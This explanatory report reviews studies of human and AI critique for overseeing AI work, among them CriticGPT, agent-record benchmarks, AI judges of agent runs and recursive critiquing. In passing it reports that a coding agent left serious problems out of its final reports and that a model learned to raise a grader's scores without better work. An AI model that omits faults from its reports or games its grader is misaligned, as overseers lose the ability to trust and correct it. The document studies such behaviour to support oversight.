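In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", which also lets through files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the weakness and named a safer function to use. An annotator who knew about the weakness would ideally write this sort of critique, because the error is local and the fix fits in a sentence.

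To get difficult examples, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors wrote critiques of the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique.

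Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than these contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they didn't know some of the Python libraries and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers acknowledge that better programmers would have caught more, but these were the people OpenAI used to check ChatGPT's code.

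Short programs therefore met three of the four conditions but often failed the most important one. Doctors who missed errors in short replies to patients had a similar problem, so keeping a text short doesn't guarantee a good check.

People were still useful when they worked with the critic. In one version of the test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often kept or deleted comments but less often added their own. Their critiques covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

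CHAI's annotators have to find the errors themselves, so they are responsible for recall as well as precision. With CriticGPT, the model did most of the searching for bugs and people mainly removed false points. Removing false points is easier, but it leaves nobody responsible for the bugs that the model misses.

The researchers also had CriticGPT examine ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT objected, a contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rechecked answers rated flawless without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The comparison is somewhat biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. About three-quarters of the objections people had to read were wrong or not very important.

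McAleese and colleagues didn't test programs spread over several files, or bugs spread over many lines. In both cases errors aren't confined to one place, and both are common in the large projects that AI agents now work on.

### Correcting drafts about agents' work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results. Its work may involve hundreds of small decisions that the user never sees. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark to test whether AI models can find the decisions that a user ought to check. It has three parts:

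- **Missing requirements:** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the instructions for 100 software projects, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. The model has to work out which decisions the instructions no longer settle and find the code that makes them.
- **Changed behaviour:** The researchers made five small changes to each of 100 projects, so that the software no longer did what its documentation described but still passed all its existing tests. The model has to find and explain the changes.
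- **Real sessions:** The researchers took 100 records of people working with coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The model has to identify the decision that the user was about to object to and the evidence for it.

Models drafted much of the answer key and people corrected it, so the study also shows how much people changed.

| What the models drafted | Share that people kept |
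|---|---|
| Explanations of the changed behaviour | 97.2%, with no change in meaning |
| Links between missing requirements and code | 66.5% |
| Sets of evidence from the real sessions | 64.0% |
| Descriptions of the decision to check in the real sessions | None with the original wording |

These differences fit the four conditions. A model explaining a changed behaviour started from a known edit in a known file, with a test that demonstrated the effect. In the real sessions, the evidence could be anywhere in a record that averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words). People corrected the drafts from these sessions much more often.

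People may have missed some faults, though, so the share they kept doesn't measure accuracy. During construction, they revised the meaning of only 14 of the 500 explanations of changed behaviour. But when a second person reviewed the material without seeing the first person's judgements, the two didn't agree on 32, so some of the explanations that people kept may be wrong, or at least debatable.

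Models also struggled with long records. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the real sessions, three models given the plain record found at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest. A program that grouped each request with the agent's actions and replies, and linked everything to its place in the record, raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53%. These scores may understate what current models can do, because the researchers ran most of the models with their reasoning turned off. They also didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see the organised evidence.

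### What an agent's report leaves out

Most users read an agent's final report, not the record of its work, so they can't critique a problem the report doesn't mention. Sun and colleagues give five examples from research tasks done by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In one, some of the test data had got into the training data, which made a new method look better than it was. In another, a connection test had passed only because the software reused a saved reply. Codex disclosed none of the five problems until the researchers added a review procedure that made it look for them. Because the researchers picked the cases, the examples don't show how common such omissions are.

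An annotator who has only the report is like someone checking the beach caption without the clip. The report might be clear, consistent and well written but still leave something out, as the caption left out the boy, and the annotator couldn't tell from the report alone.

The remedy is to check the record itself, but this can take longer than doing the task. According to *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), people need about two hours to annotate an agent's attempt at a programming task that an experienced engineer could do in about one. In the break-even formula, V is then about twice W, so a full check would take longer than doing the work by hand, even if every attempt were perfect. GDPval's reviews took about a quarter as long as the task, but they covered only the finished product.

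Pisupati and colleagues reduced the work by having AI judges first read the record of every step taken by agents that handled customer-service requests or analysed data. The judges wrote a critique of each step that looked wrong. Three data scientists with more than ten years' experience then reviewed only the runs in which a judge had flagged something, spending about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and about 30 on each data-analysis run.

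| Judge | Critiques | Right place, right reason | Right place, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The people therefore rejected or found fault with about half of the critiques. An agent that followed every critique would often have changed a step that was fine, or fixed a faulty step for the wrong reason.

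The two best judges had almost the same precision, but GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort correctly explained 250 errors and Qwen3 only 148. Since both read the same runs, Qwen3 must have missed or misexplained at least 102 errors that the other judge got right. This comparison doesn't show how many errors all the judges missed. If the agents attempted every task, about 55 of 280 runs had no flags, and no person looked at them. Having people check a random sample of those runs would have given some idea of what the judges overlooked.

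People took longer to check each flag in technical work. They spent an average of less than four minutes per flag on the customer-service runs, which had about five flags each, and more than nine minutes per flag on the data-analysis runs, which had about three.

### When a right answer is marked wrong

In the tasks so far, people could settle most disputes by looking closely enough. Research results are harder to check, because the model may now know more than the checker. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, each with a definite answer. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of less than $3 per problem.

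Several answers rejected in the first marking turned out to be right. An annotator who made the same mistake would have written a clear critique with a specific fix, and the model would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A mistaken critique is especially harmful when it is constructive, because nothing in it would lead the model to reject the fix.

An annotator who doubts a caption can replay the clip. Checking the model's answer took much longer for one of the physics problems, which adapted a published calculation to a different number of dimensions. The person best placed to check the answer was an author of the original paper, who still needed a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, the few other experts able to do it would have needed several days.

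It therefore makes sense to investigate an expert's objection to a strong model rather than automatically follow it. CHAI lets annotators appeal when they think a reviewer is wrong, but its model has to follow the critique. For work at this level, the model would also need a way to dispute critiques.

An AI critic, like the one in the CriticGPT study, might also help here. An expert who can't find the mistake in a long calculation may need only a few minutes to confirm that a particular line has a wrong sign. But this works only if the expert can judge the objection, and if that also takes a day, the expert's job is no easier.

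### Judging critiques of critiques

One proposed solution is to repeat the process. If a critique is easier to judge than the original answer, a critique of that critique may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people, mostly experienced data annotators, on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams.

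At the lowest level, people answered the questions. At the second, a person read two other people's answers and working, then decided on an answer. At the third, someone else read two of these critiques and decided again. Each higher level uses more people's work, so the researchers also combined lower-level judgements by majority vote to make the total effort roughly equal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

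| Test | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Majority vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual patterns | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

On Chinese reading, one of five tests, people got 71.6% right when they answered alone, 78.7% when they judged two answers and 84.4% when they judged two critiques. A majority vote among critiques also reached 84.4%. Across all five tests, the extra level of judging beat the vote by at most four percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 64 questions in each test. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from combining more people's work.

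Wen and colleagues then had the same people judge the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on questions that the models answered better than those people did.

| Test and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person judging two AI answers | Two AI critiques | Two AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
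| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Encouragingly, people who did worse than the model when working alone could still improve on its answers, but they had already done so after seeing two AI answers and no critiques. After that, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, by one to five questions each time. People's confidence is also an unreliable guide to when to stop. In English with the smaller model, they were slightly more confident at the last level than at the one before, although they got fewer questions right.

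The researchers also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This made the experiment more informative, but it removed the cases that are hardest for an overseer, in which a model makes the same mistake every time. When models judged each other's answers without people, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only 1.1% of the time if both answers it read were wrong, so further critiques are of little use when they all start from the same error.

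### A critic who only points in a direction

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a critic can help without knowing the answer. A comment such as "you have missed a condition" or "check the boundary case" may be enough if the stronger model can work out the rest.

This seems to conflict with CHAI's results, in which critiques without fixes were less useful. The difference is whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake. A model that has misread a camera movement may not be able to work out the right one, so the annotator has to supply it, but a model may be able to correct a careless mistake in a proof when someone asks it to check its work.

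Jin and colleagues used small AI models instead of people as the critics. A stronger model answered, a small model critiqued the answer, and the stronger model revised it.

| Test | Stronger model alone | After the weaker model's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

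The weaker model scored only 40% on the mathematics test by itself, so a critic can apparently help with problems it couldn't solve. But the improvement was only two problems out of 60. The stronger model also got a second attempt in every case, and Jin and colleagues didn't test how much it would have improved by revising without a critique.

Another comparison suggests that the second attempt itself mattered. The researchers gave the stronger model 16 attempts and counted a success if any of them was right. On the instruction test, the model succeeded 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still succeeded 88.0% of the time when the researchers picked the most harmful critique they could find and reused it for every attempt. On the science questions, harmful critiques removed the benefit: the model succeeded 83.8% of the time without critiques, 90.4% with ordinary critiques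 and 83.3% with harmful ones. The science figures are hard to interpret, however, because random guessing on a four-option question would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also used the critiques for training, after discarding the unhelpful ones. They judged helpfulness by checking whether the revised answer was correct, which isn't possible when nobody knows the answer, the case that matters most. Average accuracy on the science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

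Vague critiques may therefore be an easy way to get a strong model to reconsider its work, but they don't help the person decide whether to accept the revision.

### Tests and proof checkers

For some work, a program can make that decision. A proof checker, for example, checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Readers can then trust the result without following the argument, even if the author knows more than they do. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

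Software tests have the same limitation, since they check only the requirements that somebody has written tests for. All 500 changes that Sun and colleagues kept in their benchmark broke a documented behaviour but passed the project's existing tests. Sun and colleagues also wrote a new test for each behaviour, and those tests detected the changes.

Automatic checks can also reject good work. Pisupati and colleagues describe a data-analysis task in which an agent calculated average prices correctly and rounded them to two decimal places. The instructions hadn't mentioned rounding, but the answer key had more decimal places, so the automatic check marked the work wrong. Chandra and colleagues found two physics problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

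Mechanical checks therefore shift much of the human work from the output to the specification. CHAI's researchers, for example, spent a year defining terms. This is worthwhile when one specification covers thousands of outputs, but less so for a single research project. For some work, nobody can write a complete specification.

### Expensive work that experts can still judge

Ye and Benton call such tasks "fuzzy", and give alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. No program can mark the answers, and experts have time to judge only a few of them. These tasks are the strongest case for continued human correction, because the experts' judgement is valuable and no check that takes less of their time can fully replace it.

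Their method gets more improvement from a small amount of expert feedback. A cheap AI grader scores the model's work during training. The model eventually learns to get higher scores without doing better work, so the researchers collect new written feedback from an expert and use it to improve the grader. They tested this on short stories and on plans for AI alignment experiments. The table shows how much of the possible improvement they achieved, where 100% is the result of having the expert score everything.

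| Grader | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader with its original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader trained on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the experiment plans, adding feedback to the grader's instructions worked no better than leaving them unchanged. Training the grader worked much better. In the short-story test, a grader trained only on the expert's scores was easier for the model to exploit than one also trained on the expert's written comments. This is further evidence that the reasons for a judgement are worth recording.

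The "expert" in these tests was a more capable AI model. The tests show that the method can work with less expert feedback when that feedback is consistent and detailed, but not that people can supply it. Human experts tire, disagree with each other and cost much more. Having the expert score everything took on the order of 100,000 judgements. A tenfold reduction still leaves about 10,000, which would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

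In physics, fuzzy judgement may remain important even after models have overtaken people at calculation. Chandra and colleagues point out that before there is a calculation with a definite answer, somebody has to construct a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation. They think agents still need human experts for these earlier steps.

Experiment plans are also closer than finished results to the conditions that made captioning a good fit for the method. The plans in Ye and Benton's test were about 1,000 words, and an expert could explain a serious fault in one sentence, such as "this experiment would give the same result under both explanations". Unlike a captioner, though, the expert can't confirm an objection by replaying a clip, and some objections can only be checked conclusively by running the experiment.
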